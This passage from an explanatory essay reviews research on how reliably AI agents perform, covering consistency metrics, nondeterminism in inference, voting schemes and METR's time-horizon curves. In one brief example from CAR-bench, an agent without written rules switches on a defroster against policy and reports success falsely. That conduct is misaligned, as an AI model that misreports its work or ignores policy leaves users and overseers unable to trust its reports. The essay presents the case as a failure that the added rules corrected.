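The conclusion also depends on what counts as a matching gain. Between the bottom and top groups, accuracy rose by 49 points and reliability by 13. Requiring an equal rise in points is the simplest definition, but it is hard to defend because the two scales have different starting points and a point of reliability has no fixed relation to a point of accuracy.

It is fairer to compare how much each shortfall from a perfect score has shrunk. The failure rate falls from 71% to 22% for the most accurate agents, a reduction of 69%, while the shortfall in overall reliability has shrunk by 47%. The gap between accuracy and reliability gains is then much narrower, though it remains and varies widely across the reliability measures. The shortfall has shrunk by about three fifths for the Brier-based score, about two fifths for outcome consistency, less than a fifth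 for AUROC, and about a tenth for the score for reworded instructions.

On the third reading, the question is whether a newer agent is more dependable on the same task. Accuracy and reliability are then nearly the same, because an agent that solves a given task more often also repeats its success more often. In the five-task model, the chance of solving the task of difficulty 0 five times in a row rises from 3% to 53%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) takes this approach, defining reliability as success on every repeated run and using paired statistical tests to see which tasks start or stop meeting that standard when the setting changes.

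An average can still rise while performance on some tasks gets worse. In Milletarì and Kundu's comparison, the observed success rate rose on 291 of the 507 tasks, stayed the same on 90 and fell on 126. Many of the falls are probably due to chance, since only 164 of the changes, up or down, were statistically significant. But a company that depends on a task that did get worse has a less reliable agent, even if the benchmark average improved.

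How users should interpret the gap depends on what they do with a better agent. A firm that uses it for the same invoice work as last year should see fewer surprises. A firm that gives each new model harder work keeps its agent among borderline tasks and may see about as much inconsistency as before. The turnover of borderline tasks is then part of the firm's actual experience as well as an effect of the metric.

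### The authors' replies

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability is not redundant with accuracy, because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They accept that a perfect agent would also be reliable, just as a classifier that makes no errors treats every group equally, but they expect agents to remain far from perfect as the field keeps designing harder benchmarks.

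In the tracker, agents with nearly the same accuracy can differ on reliability measures, and accuracy alone would not reveal these differences. Two agents with accuracies of 50.3% and 49.9% have outcome consistencies of 0.55 and 0.67. Another two, with accuracies of 27.6% and 27.9%, have Brier-based scores of 0.59 and 0.46. Chance may account for some of these differences, but probably not all of them.

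The appeal to harder benchmarks is weaker. It shows that researchers will always be able to find tasks on which agents are unreliable, but agents could still become dependable on every task people gave them a year earlier. The reply also does not address a more modest version of the objection, that reliability might improve later than accuracy but well before accuracy reaches 100%. The five-task model behaves this way, and the four most accurate agents on the tracker may be starting to.

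Rabanser and colleagues are more cautious about their measures in their list of limitations than in their main text. In the limitations, they say that their way of separating reliability from capability is one of several possible strategies and may work less well in some settings.

The strong claim that the gap widens as agents become more capable fails these tests, because it compares points on unlike scales and relies on an index that can stay the same while an agent improves on every task. The narrower claim that a buyer cannot predict how an agent will fail from its accuracy alone still holds. The best evidence of a real lag comes from the two measures that accuracy affects least. When someone rewords the instructions, the most accurate agents lose nearly the same proportion of their successes as the least accurate ones. The most accurate agents are also no better than the middle group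 at recognising which of their results are wrong.

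## Randomness between runs

Some inconsistency would remain under any measure, because an agent may act differently when it gets the same request twice. This variation comes most directly from the way language models produce text.

### From scores to a chosen token

At each step, a model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, which usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. A token with score z_i gets the probability

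p_i = exp(z_i / T) / (sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j)

where T is the temperature. Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model scores the candidates for the next position.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent choosing between four moves. For simplicity, each move counts as one token.

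| Next move | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask a question | 1.0 | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

At a temperature of 1, this agent looks up the order in about two runs out of three and hands the case to a human in one out of five. A lower temperature makes the most likely move even more likely. At zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, so there is no random draw. The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, so a run with the same seed will repeat them exactly if everything else stays the same.

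### Why temperature zero is not enough

Commercial models often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero, because of rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which the machine rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

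Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He, argues that when a language model generates text, graphics chips do not combine the results of parallel additions in whatever order they finish, although this is a common explanation for differences between runs. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip gives exactly the same result each time.

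The order changes because a server handles requests from many users in batches. In a large batch, each processor core can do whole sums by itself, but in a small one the fastest method is often to split each long sum among several cores and then combine the partial sums. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, which a user cannot see or control. *Vosti* (2026) lists other things a server may do that can change the result, such as cutting a long prompt into pieces or recomputing part of a text instead of reusing stored values.

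These differences are tiny, so they change the output only when two tokens are nearly tied for the highest score. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman. The first 102 tokens were the same every time. At the next token, which began Feynman's birthplace, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After 1,000 tokens, there were 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

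When the laboratory replaced the relevant operations with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. But even the improved version of this fix took 42 seconds on a test workload that had taken 26 seconds without it. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request requiring deterministic output can slow a whole batch by 56%, and suggests that this may be why providers mostly reserve the technique for debugging and verification. Later designs reduce the slowdown. *CoRun* (2026) keeps most of the fast operations and pads the batches, since most of these operations give a token the same result at any position in a batch of a given shape. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as an ordinary server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes.

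Deterministic output would not by itself make an agent succeed more often. Agent B has an 80% chance of success on every task. If its server and tools became fully deterministic, each prompt would lead to one fixed run, and B would succeed every time on about 80% of tasks and fail every time on the rest. For these exact prompts, it would behave like agent A. Its outcome consistency would rise from 0.36 to 1 and its pass^5 from 33% to about 80%, but its accuracy would be unchanged. Its pass@5 would fall from 99.97% to about 80%, because retrying a failed task with the same prompt would no longer help. Changing a word in the prompt may amount to a new random draw, so a customer who phrases a request slightly differently could still get a different outcome.

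### How runs come apart

A different token often changes only the phrasing of a chat reply, but it can change the action an agent takes. Hydari and Iqbal describe a data agent that writes a database query for customers whose status is "active" on one run, and "active" or "pending" on another. The two queries differ by a few tokens but return different lists of customers, and everything the agent does next builds on the list it received. Similarly, a choice between two search phrases can lead an agent to different files and so to different answers.

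*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports 60,000 runs of three models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then used different strategies. Accuracy varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was counted, and its standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. If tasks vary independently of one another, even a standard deviation of 1.5 points over the benchmark's 500 tasks implies an outcome consistency of only about 0.55.

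Early differences matter more when a task offers many choices. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in real business software, finds that results vary most between runs on complex tasks that span several applications and least on simple operations within one. On one complex task, an agent completed the stage in an accounting and inventory program and then stalled. In another run, the same agent earned none of the 28 available points.

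Changing web pages and failing tools add further variation, which no setting in the model can prevent.

### Searches that find the page only sometimes

Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, looked for where repeated runs of a working product start to differ. Their agent at Adobe answers questions about software documentation and decides what to search for and how many searches to make at once. They asked it each of 739 questions ten times, with the same model, documents and settings, and checked whether it retrieved the page known to contain the answer. It found that page in at least one run for 69.4% of the questions and in every run for 50.9%. On average, a single run found it for 61.5%.

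For each question, Gupta and colleagues then compared the ten answers in pairs. A language model judged that the two answers were not equivalent in 8,092 pairs, about a quarter of the total. They traced each of these pairs back to the first step where the two runs differed.

| First difference between the two runs | Share of differing pairs |
|---|---|
| Number, type or content of searches | 43.9% |
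| Final answer only | 18.0% |
| Intermediate reasoning | 17.0% |
| One run took more steps | 12.2% |
| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9% |
| Other | 3.0% |

The most common single difference, in 20.1% of these pairs, was the number of searches in the first round. When asked about administration and usage reports, the agent started one run with four searches, some of them about audit logs, and another with three narrower searches. Gupta and colleagues conclude that search planning is the main cause of inconsistency and suggest that developers could keep the plan for each question fixed, though they have not tested this.

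The method finds the first difference between two runs, which may not be what caused their answers to differ. It counted any difference in the number of searches, but counted differences in wording only when they were considerable. The analysis also excluded pairs of runs with equivalent answers. If many of those pairs also began with different numbers of searches, the number may matter less than the table suggests.

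In 185 pairs, the agent followed the same search process but gave contradictory facts. It said in one answer that certain test environments "cannot be reset", and in another that they can be, with caution. A fixed search plan would not prevent such contradictions. Most of the variation in wording, however, was harmless. On scales where identical texts score 1, the ten answers to a question had an average similarity of 0.90 in meaning and 0.49 in wording.

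Random variation also accounts for only a small part of the failures. The agent missed the right page in 38.5% of its runs, and on 30.6% of the questions it missed the page in all ten runs. Those questions made up about four fifths of the misses. Some of those misses may not be real failures, because another page could also have contained the answer.

### Different themes from the same feedback

Open-ended analysis seems to vary even more. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, gave eight frontier models the same 100 customer-support records and asked them for the main reasons for the feedback, the main pain points and the main feature requests. Each model answered each question ten times. To compare two answers, they matched themes with similar names and calculated the "theme churn", which is

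1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂)

where M is the number of matches and K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of themes in the two answers. If two lists of five themes have two in common, the churn is 0.6.

Average churn ranged from 0.616 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.877 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A manager who asked the steadiest model twice for the top five complaints would typically see about three of them replaced. Measured churn depends on how similar two names must be to count as a match. In a second set of runs with Fable 5 on the same records, churn was 0.552 under the standard matching rule, 0.357 under a looser one and 0.812 under a stricter one. Some of the churn probably occurs because the model groups the same complaints more broadly in one run than in another, and both groupings may be reasonable.

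Bagal and colleagues then tested a more constrained method on 1,000 records, using Claude Opus 4.8 throughout. They gave the model a stored list of themes and subthemes, with each record already assigned to them, instead of having it group the records from scratch for each question. Churn fell from 0.765 to 0.104. For themes that appeared in both answers, the reported number of records had differed by an average of 24%, but with the stored list it was always the same. Dividing the records among ten copies of the model and combining their results did not help, with a churn of 0.841, so the improvement came from the stored themes.

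The constraint stops the model from making this decision anew on every run, but the stored decision can still be wrong. If the list puts billing complaints under the wrong heading, every report will repeat the mistake. Bagal and colleagues did not measure whether the steadier answers were more accurate, and they note that rebuilding the list could bring the instability back.

### Bias and variance

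Statisticians have a standard way to separate errors that repeat from errors that come and go. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply it to language models:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its errors cancel out on average. The researchers wanted to know whether highly capable models would fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal, which would show up as bias, or by behaving erratically.

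For a task graded pass or fail, with success probability p, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Agent B, at 80% on every task, has an error of 0.20, of which 0.04 is squared bias and 0.16 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.8. Agent A has the same total error, but all of it is bias, so its error-incoherence is 0.

The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, generally with at least 30 answers per question. The tasks included GPQA and MMLU, two multiple-choice tests, and software repairs from SWE-bench. Variance accounted for a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Because those questions are also harder, Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question. Accuracy was about the same, but variance accounted for a considerably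 larger share of the error in the longer attempts. This doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the variation, since a model that is undecided between answers may both reason longer and vary more. When models were given a larger reasoning budget, the share of error from variance fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4.

The results by model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. The share of error from variance fell with size on easy MMLU questions, but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues describe that rise as noisy. They also trained small models of different sizes to imitate a mathematical procedure for finding a minimum. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, so the larger models made smaller errors, but a greater share of that error came from variance.

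Error-incoherence can rise even as a model becomes more reliable. If an agent's chance of success rises from 60% to 80% on every task, its variance falls from 0.24 to 0.16, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.6 to 0.8 because bias falls faster. The measure describes the failures that remain, so it is useful for choosing a remedy.

### Do larger models vary more because they know more ways?

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models may be less consistent because they can solve a task in more ways. Hägele and colleagues similarly suggest that a model with broader abilities has more possible states and actions, which makes its behaviour harder to constrain. They say they did not investigate the mechanism, and nobody else appears to have tested it directly. A test would have to count the distinct strategies that small and large models use on the same tasks, then check whether models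 with more strategies also have more varied outcomes.

Having more strategies makes outcomes less consistent only if some of them succeed and others fail. An agent with three routes that all work is as dependable as an agent with one. Several newer results also go against the premise. GPT-6.1 Sol was much steadier than the weaker GPT-6 Luna in Bi and colleagues' tests of service breakdowns, and the leading models on APIFlow-Bench varied far less than the small ones. The conjecture might still hold for tasks near the limit of a large model's ability, where Hägele and colleagues found a noisy rise.

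### Majority voting and shared errors

If failures are random, repeating the work and taking the most common answer should remove most of them. Suppose an agent answers each yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, independently on each run. The chance that at least three of five runs are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 94%

Voting doesn't help agent A, because all five runs give the same answer. It lowers accuracy on questions that an agent usually gets wrong. For example, a 40% chance of being right falls to 32%. A more realistic agent might always solve 60% of the questions, never solve 10%, and get each of the remaining 30% right two times in three. Its accuracy is also 80%, but voting raises it only to about 84% and requires five times as many runs.

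Hägele and colleagues sampled 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as expected from theory, but bias stayed the same, so averaging did not remove the errors the model repeated across answers.

Using different models for the votes helps only if they make different mistakes. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence, including 2025 work by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues, that different models' errors become more alike as models grow. When Kaddour and colleagues' three models agreed, they were usually wrong. The models tested on APIFlow-Bench all failed the same 18 tasks, though the grading may partly explain this. Even the strongest model's errors on Humanity's First Exam were concentrated in a few families of questions.

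Voting also requires answers that can be compared and a task that can be repeated. Five agents can each propose a refund, but if all five carry it out, the customer gets the money five times. Hägele and colleagues similarly note that agents acting in the world often cannot restore the earlier state and try again.

### Giving the agent written rules

A developer can also try to make the agent decide correctly more often. In *TRACE*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this on CAR-bench, where an agent controls a car's functions through 58 tools and must obey 19 policies. After each round of tests, a second agent compares successful and failed runs and writes general rules into a "skill bank", without changing the model. At every turn of a conversation, the first agent looks up the rules that apply.

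In one test, a driver asks for the windscreen defroster. Policy requires turning the fan up to level 2 first, but the experimenters have removed the fan control. Without the skill bank, the agent turned on the defroster anyway and reported success. With it, the agent explained that it could not comply because it had no way to set the fan.

Wu and colleagues ran each task three times. The mixed share is pass@3 minus pass^3.

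| Model and tasks | Skill bank | pass@3 | pass^3 | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, public tasks | No | 87.7% | 59.9% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, public tasks | Yes | 98.5% | 94.5% | 4.0% |
| GLM-5.2, public tasks | No | 82.7% | 62.8% | 19.9% |
| GLM-5.2, public tasks | Yes | 96.8% | 84.8% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 30 hidden tasks | No | 66.7% | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 30 hidden tasks | Yes | 83.3% | 70.0% | 13.3% |

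The improvement on the public tasks is hard to interpret because Wu and colleagues used the same tasks to write the rules. They barred the second agent from recording answers or task-specific values, and rules written from GPT-5.5's runs also helped GLM-5.2, but neither fact shows how well the rules work on new tasks. The 30 hidden tasks are a fairer test. With the rules, the agent solved 21 of them on all three runs, up from 15, and the estimated cost per run rose from $0.17 to $0.27. The number it solved on only some runs fell just from five to four, while the number it never solved fell from ten to five. These counts are uncertain with so few tasks, but they suggest that the rules helped mainly by correcting errors the agent had been making on every run.

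## Errors that accumulate over long tasks

An agent that gets almost every step right can still fail most long tasks. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time, one error ruins the whole task, and the agent repairs none of its errors. Its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%. The number of steps the agent has an even chance of completing rises from 69 to 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that benchmarks of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is, because a tiny gain in accuracy on single steps lets an agent complete much longer tasks.

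Fixing an error in time helps as much as avoiding it. If the agent with 99% accuracy per step catches and fixes half of its errors in time, its chance of completing a 100-step task rises from 37% to 61%. If it fixes nine out of ten, the chance is 90%, the same as if it had made a tenth as many errors.

The calculation also assumes that errors on different steps are independent, which they were not on APIFlow-Bench. We therefore need data to tell how closely real agents follow the calculation, and most of the debate relies on data from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own.

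### How METR measures a time horizon

METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that take people from a second to more than 20 hours. The original suite had 170 tasks, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded it to 228. METR times skilled professionals on the tasks and uses the geometric mean of their successful attempts as the length of each task. It estimates the length when it has no such times, and only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured times.

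An agent attempts each task several times, typically eight. METR then fits a curve to the results, which *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out. In a simpler form, the chance of success on a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

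h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets the steepness of the fitted curve. METR reads both horizons off the same curve rather than measuring them separately. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), one of the method's main developers warns that an agent's 80% horizon can shorten when the agent gets better at very hard tasks, because its curve becomes flatter.

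A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need, not the time the agent takes, which is usually several times shorter on the tasks it completes. The horizon also applies only to the kind of work tested. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on computer tasks that depend on vision.

### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of a fatal error per unit of task length, given that none has happened yet. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, suggested that this rate is roughly constant for each agent, like the chance that a radioactive atom decays in the next minute. The chance of success is then

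p = 2^(−t / h)

so every additional 50% horizon of task length halves it. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord's model doesn't depend on how one divides up the task. A 60-minute task carries the same risk whether one treats it as a single piece or as six pieces of ten minutes.

The model has only one parameter, so the 50% horizon determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon should be about a third as long as the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32). The 90% horizon should be about a seventh as long and the 99% horizon 1/69 as long, and each additional nine of reliability shortens the horizon about tenfold.

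When Ord wrote, the best agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with horizons of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio of 0.25 was close enough to the 0.32 his curve predicted, given the noise, and he judged by eye that the curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own, with one fewer parameter. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

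People did better than the model on the longest tasks. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, their success rate would fall to 6% on 12-hour tasks, but it stayed above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier errors. He also noted that the human data mixed people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

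### What newer agents did

Later agents have departed further from the predicted ratio. METR's statement on Claude Opus 4.5, reproduced on LessWrong as *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, gives an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, less than a tenth of the 50% horizon. The last column shows what each agent's 50% horizon would imply if the hazard were constant.

| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Predicted 80% horizon |
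|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 | 19 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 53 min | 32 min | 0.18 | 56 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 | 1 h 33 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 | 3 h 51 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at most 0.19 | at least 5 h 9 min |

The top three rows use the original suite, and the other two use the larger one. The 80% value for Opus 4.6 is calculated from a noise-adjusted figure that METR published. The Mythos Preview value is the least certain because it comes from a secondary source, Blockchain News' *Claude Mythos hits 3 hour METR horizon*. METR regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable, according to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

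The other values are rough too. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon runs from 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. According to a reader in the LessWrong discussion, Opus 4.5 solved about a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks but about half of the four-to-16-hour tasks. Most of the shorter tasks were about cybersecurity, so the agent may have struggled with them more because of their subject than their length.

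A few failures on easy tasks can also change the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon. A steep curve puts success on very short tasks so close to 100% that a few failures there flatten METR's fit, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. To test this, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better, and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. That would raise the ratio from 0.10 to over 0.2, much nearer to a third. Part of the apparent gap between the two horizons therefore comes from occasional failures on easy tasks and from the choice of curve.

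### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

A low ratio can also arise when every task has a constant hazard but some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. This would happen, for example, if an agent had a half-life of 20 hours on half of the tasks and 30 minutes on the other half.

| Length of task | Success, easy half | Success, hard half | Success, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 min | 99% | 62% | 80% |
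| 2 h | 93% | 6% | 50% |
| 4 h | 87% | 0.4% | 44% |

The 80% horizon is 21 minutes and the 50% horizon is two hours, a ratio of 0.18. As tasks get longer, the agent soon fails nearly all the hard ones, and its remaining successes come from easy ones on which it rarely fails. The pooled success curve therefore drops early and then flattens. The agent's risk of failure per minute stays constant within each task, although someone who looked only at the last column might conclude that it falls as the agent works.

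Moss (2026) estimates in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that real tasks vary at least this much. In his model, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for an agent as an average task 4.7 times as long. Errors in the recorded lengths have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of its experts' guesses are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 20 minutes may take over an hour. Correcting for such errors might raise 80% horizons by about 20%, but METR considers anything from no change to a 50% increase possible.

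Because of this variation, Moss separates two meanings of an 80% horizon. The "typical" horizon is the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty, and the "marginal" horizon is the length at which it succeeds on 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks. For one recent model, apparently Opus 4.5, Moss estimated a typical horizon of about 110 minutes and a marginal horizon of about five. METR's estimate was 42 minutes. METR staff replied that their method comes closer to the marginal definition, and a statistician who works with METR built a statistical model similar to Moss's and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. These estimates differ so much that an 80% horizon is at best a rough guide.

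The 80% horizon also doesn't measure repeatability. An agent with an 80% horizon of 27 minutes might solve four out of five 27-minute tasks every time and never solve the fifth, like agent A, or it might solve each of them 80% of the time, like agent B. METR reports that on tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, near GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a calculation from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) that all runs ended the same way in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. A user with one particular 27-minute job learns little from the 80% horizon about whether the agent will do it reliably, and would learn more from a few trial runs.

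### Does the risk rise or fall during a task?

In early 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard model. He was persuaded by Hamilton (2026), in *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, who had fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data:

p = exp(−(t / s)^κ)

Here s sets the scale, and κ determines whether the hazard stays constant during the task (κ equal to 1), falls (below 1) or rises (above 1). Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. He interpreted this as a sign that agents become less likely to fail once they get through the early part of a task, and that this effect is stronger in people. Ord agreed in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) that hazard rates "systematically decline".

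The example with two kinds of task shows why this conclusion is weak, and Ord had raised the same possibility in a footnote to his original paper. Zhao proves that whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards could have produced METR's curve exactly, and so could tasks with rising hazards. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and varied difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.53, which looks like a steeply declining hazard. The low ratios in METR's data therefore rule out a single half-life for all tasks, but they don't show whether the hazard is constant within each task.

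Repeated runs can help to settle whether the hazard changes during a task. If it is constant, running a one-hour task four times carries the same total risk as running an equally difficult four-hour task once. The task length at which an agent has an even chance of four successes in a row (its four-run horizon) should then be a quarter of its ordinary 50% horizon, however much the tasks differ in difficulty. A falling hazard would make the four-run horizon even shorter, because each new run starts again at the risky beginning. Zhao reports figures by Merlet Echavarría in which the ordinary horizon is, on average, only about 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as the four-run horizon, which suggests that the hazard rises during a task.

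Zhao's own analysis, which compares pairs of runs, supports the same conclusion with less certainty. No model's 95% interval indicates a falling hazard. On the original suite, the intervals for all five leading models indicate a hazard that rises at some point. On the larger suite, nine of ten leading models show this on the full set of tasks, but none do on the tasks with measured human times. The method also assumes that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones. If difficulty for an agent grows faster than human working time, the same results would appear even if the hazard stayed constant during a run. METR's data cannot separate these explanations, because no task in the suite comes in several lengths.

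### Extrapolating to 99%

Much useful work requires reliability well above 80%, where the choice of curve matters a great deal. The table applies three curves to Opus 4.5's published horizons. The constant-hazard curve can match only one horizon at a time, so it appears twice, once fitted to each.

| Curve | Fitted to | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 50% horizon (4 h 49 min) | 4 min |
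| Constant hazard | 80% horizon (27 min) | 1 min 13 s |
| METR's logistic curve | both | 7 s |
| Weibull | both | 2.5 s |

For the logistic curve, the ratio of 27 to 289 minutes gives a 1/β of 1.71, so the task length at 99% success is 289 minutes × (1/99)^1.71, or about seven seconds. These figures are calculations from two published values, not measurements. An agent that can do 99% of four-minute jobs is useful in an office, but one that reaches 99% only on seven-second jobs is hardly worth setting up.

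The data do not strongly favour any of these curves. Hamilton compared the logistic and Weibull curves for 14 language models, and each curve fitted better for seven. Yet on Ord's reading of the full fits, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve does. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

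METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, more than its whole suite contains. That number is plausible, since an agent with a 1% failure rate would still have a 5% chance of passing 300 tasks in a row. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

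A company that needs 99% reliability on one kind of job can run the agent a few hundred times on examples of that job and count the failures. It doesn't have to decide how difficulty changes with task length.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The hazard might rise during a task partly because a model reads its own earlier mistakes, which stay in its context unless the harness removes them. Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed for a long task, so the models only had to carry out the steps. The models still failed when simple tasks became longer. They also became more likely to make a mistake when the context contained errors from previous turns, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They found that this effect adds to the ordinary difficulty of handling a long context and that it occurs in larger models too.

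Reasoning before each answer reduced the effect and let models carry out many more steps in a single turn. This may be because a model that works out each step afresh relies less on the pattern of its earlier answers.

Self-conditioning matters when errors can be repaired. It would make no difference in the simple 100-step calculation, where the task fails at the first error. An agent that has made a small mistake in a spreadsheet could go back and correct it, but the first mistake makes another more likely, so the repair has to come quickly. The effect also makes it risky to let an agent continue from a bad start. A harness that returns to the last correct state and removes the failed attempt from the context should in principle do better than one that leaves it there, though Sinha and colleagues' finding is not a test of such a harness.

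### Voting on every step

Another approach is to catch each error before the next step depends on it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) did this with a puzzle that requires moving a stack of 20 disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2^20 − 1) moves. An agent with 99.9% accuracy per move would probably make an error within the first 700 moves.

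The MAKER system gives each move of the puzzle to a separate agent, samples several answers, and makes the move once one answer has enough votes. With a threshold of three, the system completed the whole puzzle without an error. Most moves were settled quickly, and the number still undecided fell exponentially with each further round, so the first three samples accounted for nearly all of the cost.

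Voting at each step works well because independent errors rarely coincide. If a model gives the same wrong answer 1% of the time, that answer will be the first to get three votes about once in 100,000 steps, which would still mean about ten errors in the puzzle. At an error rate of 0.1%, this happens about once in 100 million steps, and the system will almost certainly finish. The method therefore needs a model that is already very accurate on single steps. Like voting on whole tasks, it also works less well when samples share the same errors. A few moves in the puzzle took many more rounds of voting than others, which Meyerson and colleagues treat as a sign of correlated errors. They reduce the problem by "red-flagging", discarding answers that show signs of being unreliable.

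The puzzle suits this method unusually well because a known rule determines every move, the position of the disks contains everything the next agent needs, and any two answers can be checked for an exact match. Some office work comes close, such as copying records between databases or checking invoices against fixed rules. In that work, too, the system would have to vote before acting, since it cannot take back a payment.

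METR excludes long tasks that split easily into independent pieces, reasoning that 1,000 one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is repairing a complex system in which each fix exposes a new problem, and the next step makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Voting on each step is hard in such a task because five sensible engineers might choose five different next steps. Step-level voting can make execution extremely reliable once somebody has a correct plan, but it helps much less with finding one.

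### Recovering from errors

When tasks are hard to divide this way, success depends heavily on whether agents can repair their own mistakes. In METR's earliest work on this, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read the records of 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model from 2023 and 32 by a newer model. The older model tended to repeat actions that had already failed, while the newer one adapted to its mistakes much more often. But agents still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback or when they had to seek out information.

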